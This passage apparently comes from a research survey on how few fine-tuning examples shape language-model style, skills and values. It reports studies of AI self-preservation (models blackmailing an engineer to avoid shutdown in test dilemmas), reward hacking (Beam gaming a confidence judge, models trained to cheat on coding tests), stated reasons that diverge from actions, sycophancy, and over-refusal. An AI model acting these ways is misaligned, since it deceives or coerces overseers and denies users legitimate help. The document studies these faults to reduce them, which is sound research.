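Their method, DITTO, begins with a short round of SFT. The model then writes its own answers to the same prompts, and DPO trains it to prefer the author's text to these answers. In other pairs, the preferred answer comes from a later version of the model and the rejected one from an earlier version. If a person writes seven demonstrations and the model generates ten answers for each, a single round produces 70 comparisons with the author's text.

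GPT-4 judged which of two texts sounded more like a held-out piece by the author. DITTO won an average of 77% of its comparisons with other methods. Ordinary SFT on the same seven examples also did fairly well, winning 57% of its comparisons for emails and blog posts and 74% for news articles.

Shaikh and colleagues then varied the number of demonstrations for the ten email and blog writers. Compared with training on one demonstration, DITTO's win rate was 5% higher with two, 11.9% higher with three and 15.4% higher with seven. Most of the gain had come by the third demonstration, although the experiment covered only ten writers and at most seven demonstrations, and a model judged the outputs.

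A user study gave similar results. Sixteen participants each wrote four demonstration emails and later compared new emails without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO's emails won 68.8% of their comparisons, those from ordinary SFT won 55.5%, and those from GPT-4 with the same examples in its prompt won 51.6%. Writing demonstrations was also a more efficient use of time than judging answers. In a test with one author, training on 500 judgements about which of two answers was better worked less well than DITTO with four demonstrations.

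These results depend on a starting model that can already follow instructions. When Shaikh and colleagues applied ordinary SFT to the base version of Mistral 7B, its texts won only 10.4% of comparisons with DITTO's. They suspect that a handful of examples is too few to teach a model both to follow instructions and to write in a particular style. The specialised models also lost some general abilities, and some refused to write programs, saying they did not know how to code.

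### One thousand general examples or twenty thousand

In a wider comparison, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, 2025) trained 1,070 models from 12 base models of about 7 billion weights each, using ten datasets for chat, code, mathematics and other language tasks. For three of the base models, they compared 1,000 examples with 20,000 from the same source. The larger sets gave no consistent advantage in accuracy.

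Harada and colleagues found that LIMA's examples brought smaller gains than 1,000 examples drawn at random from either of two larger datasets, Alpaca and UltraChat. This supports Zhou and colleagues' claim that a thousand examples can be enough, but not their emphasis on careful selection. When Zhou and colleagues had people compare answers, however, the model trained on LIMA did better than one trained on the whole of Alpaca. The tests may explain the difference, since most of Harada and colleagues' benchmarks measured mathematics, coding or knowledge.

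The best predictor of improvement was how familiar the training text already was to the base model. Harada and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which comes from the average loss per token:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2 and the end marker 0.5, the average loss is 1.15 and the perplexity is about 3.2. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about three equally likely tokens at each step. Datasets with lower perplexity tended to produce larger gains, and perplexity predicted the gains better than the examples' length or how similar their subject was to the test's did.

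That result fits the idea that fine-tuning works best when it brings out something the model can almost do already. But it is a correlation across ten datasets, which differ in many other ways. It also doesn't mean that developers should choose the most predictable answers, because a model learns little from a demonstration it would have written anyway.

By contrast, when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, it kept getting better at following instructions up to 4,000 examples. A model's average score across many benchmarks can stay flat while its answers to ordinary requests improve, so a plateau on one test does not mean there is one on another.

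### Competition mathematics with about a thousand examples

In 2025, two teams extended the case for small datasets from chat to reasoning. In one of the papers, *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B Instruct on 1,000 questions with written-out reasoning, chosen for difficulty, variety and quality. The model scored 50% on AIME24, a set of problems from a demanding American mathematics competition. Without any further training examples, its score rose to 57% when the researchers made it reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it would have stopped.

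In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on 817 problems and raised its AIME24 score from 16.5% to 57.1%. They had started with tens of millions of problems, removed those a smaller model could solve in a few attempts, and kept those that even strong reasoning models often got wrong. The count of 817 doesn't reflect this filtering or the use of other models to write many of the solutions.

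They also trained the model on two much larger datasets. It scored 6.5% with 100,000 examples from NuminaMath, worse than before training, and 50.2% with the 114,000 examples in OpenThoughts-114k. A well-chosen small dataset can therefore beat a large one, but we can't conclude that 817 examples are as good as 8,000 chosen in the same way, because the larger sets had different problems and solutions.

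The choice of problems alone had a large effect. Ye and colleagues made three sets of 500 problems, all with solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Replacing the easiest set with past competition problems raised the AIME24 score by 16 points, to 51.5%. This need not conflict with Harada and colleagues' preference for familiar text, because a hard problem can have a solution written in familiar language. In their survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training*, Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) conclude that the best subset depends on the task and the available resources.

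Ye and colleagues also gave the same 817 examples to Qwen1.5 32B, an older model with the same architecture and size but trained on less mathematical data, and of lower quality. It scored 10.0% on AIME24, against 57.1% for the newer model, and 60.4% on the easier MATH500, against 94.8%. The examples were therefore enough only for a model that had already learned a great deal of mathematics.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) interprets the s1 result as a sign that reasoning ability is latent in pretrained weights. That goes a little too far, because Qwen2.5 32B Instruct had also been post-trained. So had both models in the LIMO comparison, which means the difference between them may not come entirely from pretraining. This possibility is worth taking seriously because Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that post-training made high scores much easier to reach with little added information.

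### Seventy-eight examples for an agent, or a hundred thousand

Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMI*, fine-tuned GLM-4.5, a model with 355 billion weights, on 78 demonstrations of long software and research tasks. Four doctoral students had worked through each task with GPT-5 until it was completed. The model's average score on AgencyBench, a set of ten such tasks, rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. Training on 10,000 examples from another coding dataset raised it only to 47.8%, and two other datasets lowered it.

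Much of this gain may be specific to the test. Xiao and colleagues collected the demonstrations in the same command-line program they used for AgencyBench. The example request they print, to build the board game Gomoku in stages, closely matches one of the ten test tasks. If the 78 demonstrations included that request, the score on that task would be weak evidence of how well the model handles new ones. On other benchmarks, without the command-line program, the average score rose only from 48.7% to about 50%.

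GLM-4.5 was also a capable agent before this training. The same 78 demonstrations raised the score of GLM-4.5-Air, a smaller model from the same family, from 17.0% to 34.3%, which was still below GLM-4.5's score before training.

The Open Thoughts project has instead built large datasets. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) developed its methods for reasoning data, and *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) covers data for agents. *OpenThoughts-Agent* trained Qwen3 8B on datasets of 316 to 100,000 examples and tested it on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix real software faults. The model solved 24.3% of the tasks after training on 10,000 examples, 26.3% after 31,600 and 39.7% after 100,000.

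The first tripling of the data added two points and the second added 13, so someone who had stopped at 31,600 could easily have reported a plateau. The second tripling also raised scores on another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, from 7.9% to 10.9%.

The LIMI and OpenThoughts-Agent results are compatible. A few dozen long demonstrations may be enough to direct a large model that already has agent skills towards a particular way of working, while a model with 8 billion weights still has to learn those skills. Nobody in these studies tested this directly by training the same model on 78 and on 100,000 examples of the same kind.

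### The figures side by side

The table combines these results with figures from earlier experiments. A plateau counts as shown only if the researchers varied the number of examples and the measured benefit levelled off.

| Study | Behaviour | Starting model | Examples | Effect | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Following a complicated format | LLaMA 65B, alongside LIMA's other examples | 6 | Succeeded on the few prompts tested | Not tested |
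| Shaikh and colleagues | One person's writing style | Mistral 7B Instruct | 7 | Won 77% of comparisons | Mostly level after 3 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Refusing harmful requests | LLaMA 65B, alongside LIMA's other examples | 13 | Safe answers to 80% of sensitive prompts | Not tested |
| Zhou and colleagues | Holding a conversation | LLaMA 65B, alongside LIMA's other examples | 30 | Excellent turns rose from 45% to 76% | Not tested |
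| Solaiman and Dennison | Answering at the right length, with correct punctuation | GPT-3 175B | About 60 | Most measures levelled off | Shown |
| Xiao and colleagues | Long agent tasks | GLM-4.5 | 78 | Rose from 45.1% to 73.5% | Assumed |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Laying out a solution | Llama and Mistral models | 100 | Most of the improvement in format | Shown |
| Wang and colleagues | Returning to good behaviour | GPT-4o trained on insecure code | 120 to 200 | Almost no misalignment on the main test | Shown on that test only |
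| Bianchi and colleagues | Refusing harmful instructions | LLaMA 7B, alongside 20,000 general examples | 500 to 1,000 | Much less harmful answers | Suggested, with over-refusal at 2,000 |
| Ye and colleagues | Competition mathematics | Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 817 | Rose from 16.5% to 57.1% | Assumed |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Competition mathematics | Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 1,000 | Reached 50% | Not shown by this score |
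| Harada and colleagues | General benchmarks | Three base models of about 7B | 1,000 | As good as 20,000 on the whole | Shown between two sizes |
| Zhao and colleagues | Following instructions | Mistral 7B | 4,000 | Nearly matched the official chat model | None by 4,000 |
| *OpenThoughts-Agent* | Fixing software | Qwen3 8B | 100,000 | Reached 39.7% | None by 100,000 |

Adding examples most clearly stops helping when a model is learning format and style, as both supporters and critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis would expect. For skilled work, the models that needed few examples were already strong, and performance did not plateau in the experiment with the widest range of dataset sizes. Refusals fall in between, because a model can learn to refuse from few examples but needs a more varied set to learn when refusing is wrong.

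We can't tell from these numbers whether fine-tuning selects a style or a character. Either could take few examples, and the 120 to 200 examples that repaired GPT-4o restored a character OpenAI had already trained. The table also has no curve for honesty or for agreement with a written value, which is the behaviour PALMS was meant to teach. The 2026 studies that varied the amount of data, at Baseten and in the Open Thoughts project, measured loss or task success instead.

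### Estimating the number for a new behaviour

A developer can sometimes roughly estimate how many examples a task needs before collecting much data. *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) presents a way to predict the number needed to reach scores between 40% and 95%. The prediction uses a measure computed on 32 examples, focusing on the parts where the model is least confident, and was still better than chance with eight examples. The method could identify tasks that needed only a small dataset. To use it for tone or refusals, a developer would first have to define a way to score them.

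The more direct approach is to train on several sizes of the same dataset and compare the results, but the test set has to be large enough. If two models each pass a proportion $p$ of $n$ test prompts, and their results are independent, the standard error of the difference between them is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If two models each pass about 80% of 50 test prompts, the standard error of the difference between their pass rates is 8 percentage points, so the developer could easily miss a 10-point improvement and conclude that more examples had stopped helping. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error is 1.8 points. Testing both models on the same prompts and comparing their results prompt by prompt usually reduces the error further.

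## Whether trained values carry over to situations unlike the examples

The three views also differ on how far a behaviour should carry beyond its examples. If pretraining gave the model an ability, even narrow examples might bring it out in every kind of situation. If the examples teach only style, then tone and layout should carry over but a value should not. If fine-tuning selects a character, training on one value should change others too. The PALMS test included unfamiliar questions, but they had the same question-and-answer format as the training data, so they could not show which view is right.

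### Following instructions without training on them

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024), Hewitt, Liu and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to behave like an assistant from answers alone. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and an early version of OLMo 7B on the answers from LIMA's 1,030 examples, without the questions. A model judge compared each result with the same base model fine-tuned on both questions and answers, adjusting for length. The Llama model trained only on answers won 43.3% of comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality, and the untuned base model won 2.4%. For OLMo, the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%.

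Just under 10% of LIMA's answers restate the question, which could have revealed what the user had asked. When the researchers removed most of the restatements, OLMo's win rate was still 43.3%.

Hewitt and colleagues think the base model can already match answers to questions, but gives every good answer a low probability. To check, they gave models a question with its own answer and a good answer to a different question. The base Llama model gave the right answer a higher probability 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the model trained on questions and answers. Training on answers alone makes good answers in general more likely, and the model can already match them to questions.

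The next experiment used the same questions but limited the training data to one narrow task. The table shows how often each model beat the one trained on LIMA's questions and answers.

| Training data | Examples | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School mathematics | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
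| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only to write poems could still explain in ordinary prose how US states got their names. Models trained on chess games were the exception, and answered almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because chess games begin with so few different moves.

Finally, they got a base model to follow instructions without any training. They multiplied its probability for each possible next token $w$ by a probability from three hand-written rules:

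$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\;p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $x$ is the text so far and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The first rule makes the end marker more likely as the answer gets longer. The second penalises tokens the answer has already used. The third changes the probabilities of 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts, for instance making "I" and "should" less likely. If the first rule has raised the end marker's score by 4 and the other scores are zero, it multiplies the marker's odds by $e^4$, or about 55, which raises a 2% chance of stopping to 53%.

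With these rules, the base Llama model won 24.4% of comparisons, about as many as it won after the best single-task training. Removing the rule for ending answers lowered its win rate to 10.4%.

Rules about stopping and repetition contain no information about US states or kickball, so the ability to answer questions on those subjects must have come from pretraining. This strongly supports the view that the ability was latent. It also undermines the idea that the content of LIMA's examples taught the model to follow instructions, since training on poems had part of the same effect. The models were still much worse than one trained on LIMA, with a win rate of 24%, so good examples can still add a lot. Llama 2's pretraining data may also have included instructions with answers, but results were similar for OLMo, whose developers had not deliberately included any.

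The same results are less encouraging for someone trying to teach a value, because the property the poems had in common did not carry over to other requests. The model trained on mathematics used the dataset's notation for questthat resembled the training problems. It answered most other questions as a general assistant would, but kept the meaningless habit of ending its answers with four hash signs and a number, as every training answer had. Almost any dataset might bring out a value that the model's general assistant behaviour already includes, but a value it lacks may appear only on prompts like the training ones.

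### Training on one value at a time

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured how training a model on one value changes its other values. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, such as giving honest feedback on creative work and not moralising unasked. For each value, they used a language model to generate 5,000 prompts and answers, then fine-tuned a separate copy of each of four base models on them. The base models had 7 to 32 billion weights. For 49 of the values, they also trained copies with DPO on 4,000 pairs of answers from existing preference datasets.

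The tests were 11,188 situations in which two values recommend different actions. A model judge scored how far each response followed a value, giving an average score between 0 and 1. If the score for a value is $a$ before training and $a'$ afterwards, the effect is

$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \geq a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

When a score rises, this is the calculation Domingues and colleagues used for bad behaviour. When it falls, the result is the share of the original score that the model has lost, written as a negative number, so a fall from 0.60 to 0.45 gives −0.25.

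Across the models and training methods, the effect on the trained value averaged between 0.26 and 0.42. Other values changed less, but still substantially. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with DPO, the trained value rose by an average of 0.33, while the others moved up or down by an average of 0.18. In the worst case, training on one value reduced another by 0.79, most of the way to the model never following it.

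Liu and colleagues sorted a larger list of values into four groups, according to the model's internal activity when it applied them. One group concerns users' emotional wellbeing and relationships, another rigorous work, a third the interests of society and third parties, and a fourth honesty and professional norms. Training on values from the same group tended to have similar side effects. The paper also cites studies in which training on good values had bad side effects. Models trained to be more empathetic became more likely to promote conspiracy theories, and models trained on a range of beneficial values became more sycophantic.

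The similarity in wording between the descriptions of two values, as measured by a program, was almost useless for predicting whether training on one value would change the other. Its correlation with the actual effects was 0.05. The best methods, which compared the model's activations when it followed a value with those when it went against it, reached 0.45. No measure of similarity could have exceeded about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, whereas training on honesty might affect tact more than the reverse. A thoughtful person might do better than a program that compares sentences, but the study tested only automatic methods.

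The pattern of side effects depended more on the training method than on the model. The patterns correlated at 0.87 to 0.94 between two models trained the same way, but only at 0.58 to 0.69 between SFT and DPO. The difference may be due to the data, since the SFT examples were synthetic and the DPO pairs came from general preference datasets. The SFT runs also started from base models, so some of the changes in other values may have come from learning to act as an assistant.

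This is good evidence that training a model on one value also changes its others, as we would expect if fine-tuning selects a character. But 5,000 examples is near the upper limit for a small dataset, and a model wrote them under instructions to put the chosen value above everything else. A person writing 200 examples would probably balance several values in each answer, which could reduce the effect on other values.

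Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with DPO on 64 different sets of six values. They then put an answer that violated one of the values into the conversation, as if the model had written it, and asked the model to continue. Models returned to their trained values more reliably when the six values had similar internal representations, with a correlation of 0.43, which gives some reason to choose values that the model represents similarly.

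### Documents about values before the demonstrations

If a few demonstrations fit several lessons, a developer could try to influence which one the model learns. One method is alignment midtraining, in which a base model is trained on documents about its intended values, written like ordinary web pages, reports or articles, before it is fine-tuned on demonstrations.

In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li and colleagues released models trained on documents before demonstrations. Baines, Bostock and colleagues remeasured the released models in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), using a score that alignment training should lower. Qwen2.5 scored 0.674 at first, 0.479 after training on demonstrations with written-out reasoning, and 0.033 when the documents came before the demonstrations. For Qwen3, the figures were 0.509, 0.140 and 0.107. Adding the documents made a large difference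 for Qwen2.5 but a small one for Qwen3, whose score had already fallen most of the way with demonstrations alone.

Baines and colleagues then built a cleaner test, in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages in an invented world. The model can choose the cheapest crew, or it can follow a charter that has rules about qualifications and gives priority to crews who have had fewer voyages. The researchers trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both copies then received the same general training and the same 8,192 demonstrations, in which following the charter and maximising profit always led to the same choice.

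When the researchers tested the models on cases where the two motives conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Both had trained on identical demonstrations, but they generalised in opposite ways because of the text they had been given beforehand.

The effect was fragile. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the demonstrations, or 2%, with cases that favoured profit over the charter, the first model followed the charter only 13% of the time. The reverse change cut the second model's preference for profit from 92% to 46%. Only those 164 demonstrations distinguished between the two motives, because the other 98% fit both equally well. A few examples in a hand-written dataset may likewise determine what the model learns from the rest.

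Questioning the models would not have revealed the change. The model that had switched to profit still described the charter accurately and expressed a preference for following rules about as often as the model that followed the charter.

Documents were also a weak substitute for demonstrations of particular rules. In another experiment, the demonstrations covered five of the charter's seven rules, and the other two appeared only in the documents. The documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's adherence to these two rules from 19% to 53%, and Gemma 3 27B's from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two rules only in general terms, without worked examples. In a second setting, an invented programming language, models followed the rules that weren't demonstrated less often as fine-tuning went on.

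Most of these results come from a single training run per condition, and Baines and colleagues expect AI companies to have better methods. But another team also found a gap between a model's stated beliefs and how it generalises. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating on coding tests as acceptable to developers, hoping it could then learn to cheat without emergent misalignment. The model adopted the belief and maintained it when challenged, but after learning to cheat it became more misaligned than a model not trained on the documents. Documents did steer later training when they linked cheating to new ethical opinions. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more predictably than they can override an old one.

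### Demonstrations that explain themselves

The crew assignments showed the model a choice but not the reason for it. A choice alone is consistent with every principle that would have led to it, but an explanation can rule some of them out. Anthropic tested whether explanations help while trying to stop Claude from taking harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

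In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) began with demonstrations that closely resembled the test. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal by acting unethically, and selected about 10,000 transcripts in which it did not act unethically. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these examples reduced misaligned behaviour in three tests from an average of 22% to 15%. The researchers then produced new answers with an added instruction, for example to be open about uncertainty and respect established rules, and removed the instruction before training. In the new answers, the assistant still behaved well but also discussed its ethical reasons. Training on these answers reduced the rate to about 3%.

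They also tried examples that looked quite different from the test. In these, a user facing the dilemma asks for advice, and the assistant gives a considered answer in line with Claude's constitution. The assistant has no tools and nothing of its own at stake.

| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
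| Dilemmas like the test, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice dataset did as well as test-like data 28 times its size. If its conversations were 750 to 3,000 tokens long, it had 1,000 to 4,000 of them. That is within the range of a small dataset, although Claude wrote the conversations, so they were not hand-written. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader automated assessment of behaviour.

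Anthropic's released models show the same contrast. The company trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training data, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those dilemmas. The blackmail test alone would therefore have overstated how well the training worked.

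In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%, barely better than with no training, so the subject of the advice was not enough to produce the improvement. The rewriting could have changed the answers' length and tone as well as their reasoning, though, and Rao and colleagues' experiments on financial advice showed that a difference in length can matter a lot. The evidence therefore strongly supports explaining reasons in practice, but it does not show that the reasons themselves caused the improvement.

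A model also may not act on the reasons it gives. Baines and colleagues read the reasoning of a model trained on charter documents and found that it quoted the charter to narrow down the crews, then chose the cheapest one anyway.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained on a large collection of documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, which reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. The stories could describe a character's thinking as it made a decision, and none was specifically about blackmail. But the good behavior did not carry over equally to every role. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a test scenario had a name other than Claude.

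### Does SFT memorise while RL generalises?

SFT may be the wrong method for training behavior that carries over to new situations. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compared SFT with RL on an arithmetic game and on finding a route from images, then tested the models under changed rules and with unfamiliar images. Models trained with RL coped with the changes, while those trained with SFT kept to the rules they had learned. But the RL models needed SFT first to stabilize the format of their answers.

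Later studies attribute much of the difference to the SFT data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that the models had been trained with instructions in one fixed wording. A model trained this way can predict the answers without using the instruction, so training doesn't teach it to respond when the instruction changes. Varying the instructions during training solved this problem, and including worked reasoning helped the models with harder versions of the tasks. With both changes, SFT matched or beat RL. For models that process images, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) similarly tries to close the gap by filtering the training data.

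Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, argued that earlier comparisons of reinforcement learning (RL) and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had given RL more data. RL typically learns from several attempts at each problem (eight in their experiments), while SFT learns from one correct solution. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 sets of tasks in other areas, such as science and planning. RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one solution per problem did worse than RL, but with about 39,000 correct solutions it nearly matched RL, and with 138,000 attempts, including wrong ones, it matched or beat it. The larger datasets included more of the rare methods of solving a problem, and the model used these methods on the new tasks.

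The source of the solutions also mattered. With one solution per problem, solutions from an RL-trained version of the same model led to better generalisation than solutions from a stronger model, and a 70–30 mixture of the two was better still. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Adapt SFT Data for Better Reasoning Generalization*, found that training on the original worked solutions lowered the average accuracy of a model with 0.6 billion weights by 9.55 points. After a copy of the model learned to rewrite the solutions to suit it, training on the rewritten solutions raised accuracy by 2.80 points.

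SFT can therefore generalise well in reasoning, but this is only partly encouraging for small datasets. Varying the wording of prompts is easy. A dataset of 138,000 solutions is far from small, although its lesson about covering rare methods may also apply to a few hundred examples.

These studies also used tasks with checkable answers, and RL may not have the same advantage when the goal is to teach values. Baines and colleagues repeated their crew experiment on Gemma 4 26B with RL in place of SFT. They rewarded choices that fit both motives, so the reward, like an ambiguous demonstration, did not determine which motive the model should learn. After SFT, charter-following was 34 percentage points higher in models given the charter documents than in models without them. After RL without written reasoning, the difference was 8 points, and all the models leaned towards profit.

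### A test for one value

Suppose a developer wants a model to point out serious flaws in users' work, even when the users are hoping for praise. The developer writes 200 demonstrations in which users share short stories and poems. About a third of the pieces have no serious flaw, and for these the developer writes answers that say so, because otherwise the model could fit the examples by criticising everything.

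To test whether the model has learned the value or only the style of the answers, the developer trains two more copies on datasets of the same size. One dataset keeps the pieces and verdicts but replaces the reasons with neutral descriptions of the pieces. In the other, users ask factual questions about the same pieces, such as who the narrator is, so honesty about flaws never comes up. The answers in all three datasets have the same average length, the same mixture of lists and paragraphs, and similar openings. If the model trained on factual questions also becomes more candid, the ability was already present before training, and the demonstrations of candour explain less of the improvement.

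The test prompts come in pairs that are identical except that one piece of work contains a planted flaw. The developer drops any flaw that the starting model can't find when asked directly, since missing it would show a lack of skill and not a lack of candour. The score is

$$D = P(\text{mentions the flaw} \mid \text{flawed}) - P(\text{reports a serious flaw} \mid \text{sound})$$

A model scores zero if it criticises everything or praises everything. The judge is given the planted flaw and checks only whether the answer identifies it, so headings and a confident tone add no points.

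The developer tests new stories first, then changes the subject, the format and both together. New subjects might include budgets, wedding speeches and experiment plans. New formats might include a request in the middle of a long conversation, a one-sentence limit, or an agent task in which the AI has a different name. The one-sentence limit is another check on length, because the model cannot just copy the shape of its training answers. The results might look like this, with invented scores in percentage points.

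| Test prompts | Starting model | Trained on factual questions | If the model imitates | If the model generalises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New stories, same format | 20 | 22 | 75 | 75 |
| New subjects, same format | 20 | 21 | 30 | 68 |
| New stories, new format | 18 | 20 | 35 | 66 |
| New subjects and format | 18 | 19 | 20 | 60 |

A test set taken from the training data would measure the first row, which cannot distinguish imitation from generalisation. A high score on new subjects but not in new formats would mean that the value was tied to the layout of the conversation, and the reverse would mean that it was tied to creative writing.

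The developer should also make honesty harder, for example by having the user say they have already paid to print the book. In the crew experiment, models trained on the ambiguous demonstrations kept following the charter as its choice became more expensive. After training on the 2% of conflicting examples, they abandoned it more readily as the price rose. A test with only easy cases could miss such a difference.

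With 200 pairs in each row, a model that mentions 70% of the flaws and wrongly criticises 10% of the sound pieces would score 60, with a standard error of about 4 points. That is precise enough to distinguish the last two columns wherever they differ in the table. The developer would also need to train each of the three copies several times to allow for differences between runs.

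## Whether a fix causes new faults or is lost in later training

The three views also imply different outcomes for a repair. If demonstrations bring out abilities the model already has, a few more examples should correct a fault without changing much else. If they teach only a style, the model may improve on prompts like the new examples and keep failing on others. If they strengthen a character, correcting one fault could change many other behaviours. Developers rarely stop at SFT, so a repair may also have to last through preference training and RL.

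### The nearest unblocked strategy

Critics of case-by-case repair think each new example treats one symptom, and the model then fails in a similar way. Eliezer Yudkowsky described this problem in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. If developers add a penalty to rule out the harmful action an AI ranks highest, the AI may next choose the most similar action that escapes the penalty. Similarly, a chatbot that has learned not to name a user's illness might name the drug that treats it.

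Yudkowsky did not expect demonstrations to solve the problem. *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues that telling good outcomes from bad ones takes so many distinctions that a set of examples made by people "would be unlikely to cover and stabilize all the dimensions". Developers would therefore meet the problem again each time they patched the AI and then gave it more freedom to act. People who share this view think a goal that covered everything developers care about would avoid most of the problem, but that nobody yet knows how to specify one.

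The objection applies most directly to a system that searches for the highest-scoring action. SFT trains a model to predict demonstrated answers, so the model does not necessarily search for a way around the new examples. But it can still fail on some prompts. The GPT-4o models that Dubiński and colleagues re-aligned behaved well on ordinary questions but badly on prompts that resembled the insecure code.

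RL searches for high-scoring answers, which caused a problem when Reflection trained Beam to admit uncertainty. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection first used a five-level reward, ranging from a confident correct answer down to a confident wrong one. The judge inferred confidence from the wording, and the model learned to exploit this. Reflection then cut the reward to three levels, with 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, and had the judge treat hedged answers as declining. Under this reward, answering scores higher on average than declining only if the model has a better than even chance of being right.

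*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* considers one reply to Yudkowsky, that an AI that had seen enough patches might infer what they had in common and apply it to cases nobody had patched. A commenter added that people who patch today's chatbots know their systems well enough to write "a semi-general patch". The disagreement is about generalisation, and Anthropic's work on blackmail gives each side some support. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas close to the test and still misbehaved in more distant situations, while advice that included reasons improved an earlier model's behaviour more widely.

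### Debugging with regression tests

Programmers also debug software one case at a time. When they fix a bug, they usually keep a test that would detect it and rerun all their old tests after every change. These regression tests show whether a new fix has undone an old one.

Marco Tulio Ribeiro and Scott Lundberg applied the same idea to language models in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (2022). In their process, called AdaTest, a language model suggests tests similar to those the target model has already failed, and a person decides which are valid. The developer trains the target model on the failures, then searches for bugs again, including any that the repair introduced. Ribeiro and Lundberg reported that this helped users fix bugs without adding new ones. Their tasks included classifying the sentiment of a text, which people can usually agree on, though they agree less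 often about how candid or cautious a chatbot should be.

Even when some repairs cause new faults, repeated rounds can help. In the earlier example of a revision round, the new demonstrations fixed 14 of 24 failures and caused four new ones. If every round fixed the same share and added four more, the number of failures after each round would be

$$F_{n+1} = \frac{10}{24}\,F_n + 4$$

In this example, the number of faults falls from 24 to 14, then to about 10 and 8, and levels off at about 7. More rounds would not bring it to zero, because each round eventually causes as many new faults as it repairs. To do better, the developer would have to cause fewer new faults per round, for instance by adding demonstrations that protect behaviour the model already gets right.

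Regression tests address only part of Yudkowsky's objection. They can detect the return of an old fault, but not a similar fault that nobody has written a test for. AdaTest reduces this gap by searching near known failures, but it would be less likely to find a side effect in an apparently unrelated kind of conversation.

### The model that asked too many questions

Reflection caused a side effect when it taught Beam's alignment model to work with users on tasks involving tools. In some of the training tasks, a simulated customer left out information the model needed, so the model had to ask for it. After this training, Reflection noticed the model asking needless follow-up questions in ordinary conversations.

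Reflection corrected the habit by changing the RL reward, without writing new demonstrations. Beam already received a reward for answers that a judge preferred, and Reflection added two graders to detect gaming of this reward. One penalised unnecessary content, such as follow-up questions and remarks vouching for the model's own answer. The other penalised responses that withheld content, for example by asking for clarification instead of answering or by refusing without good reason.

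The graders' scores multiplied the original reward. For example, if the judge gave an answer 0.8 and one grader applied a factor of 0.5, the reward fell to 0.4. Reflection set each penalty based on how often people agreed with the grader's complaints, so an unreliable complaint reduced the reward less. The penalties made follow-up questions and clarifications less common, although Reflection gives no rates.

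The original demonstrations correctly showed the model asking for essential information, such as the date of a flight it had to book, but the training did not make clear enough when a question was unnecessary. Someone writing a small dataset could pair each request that lacks essential information with a similar one that the model can answer straight away. Bianchi and colleagues' overcautious models had a similar problem with refusals.

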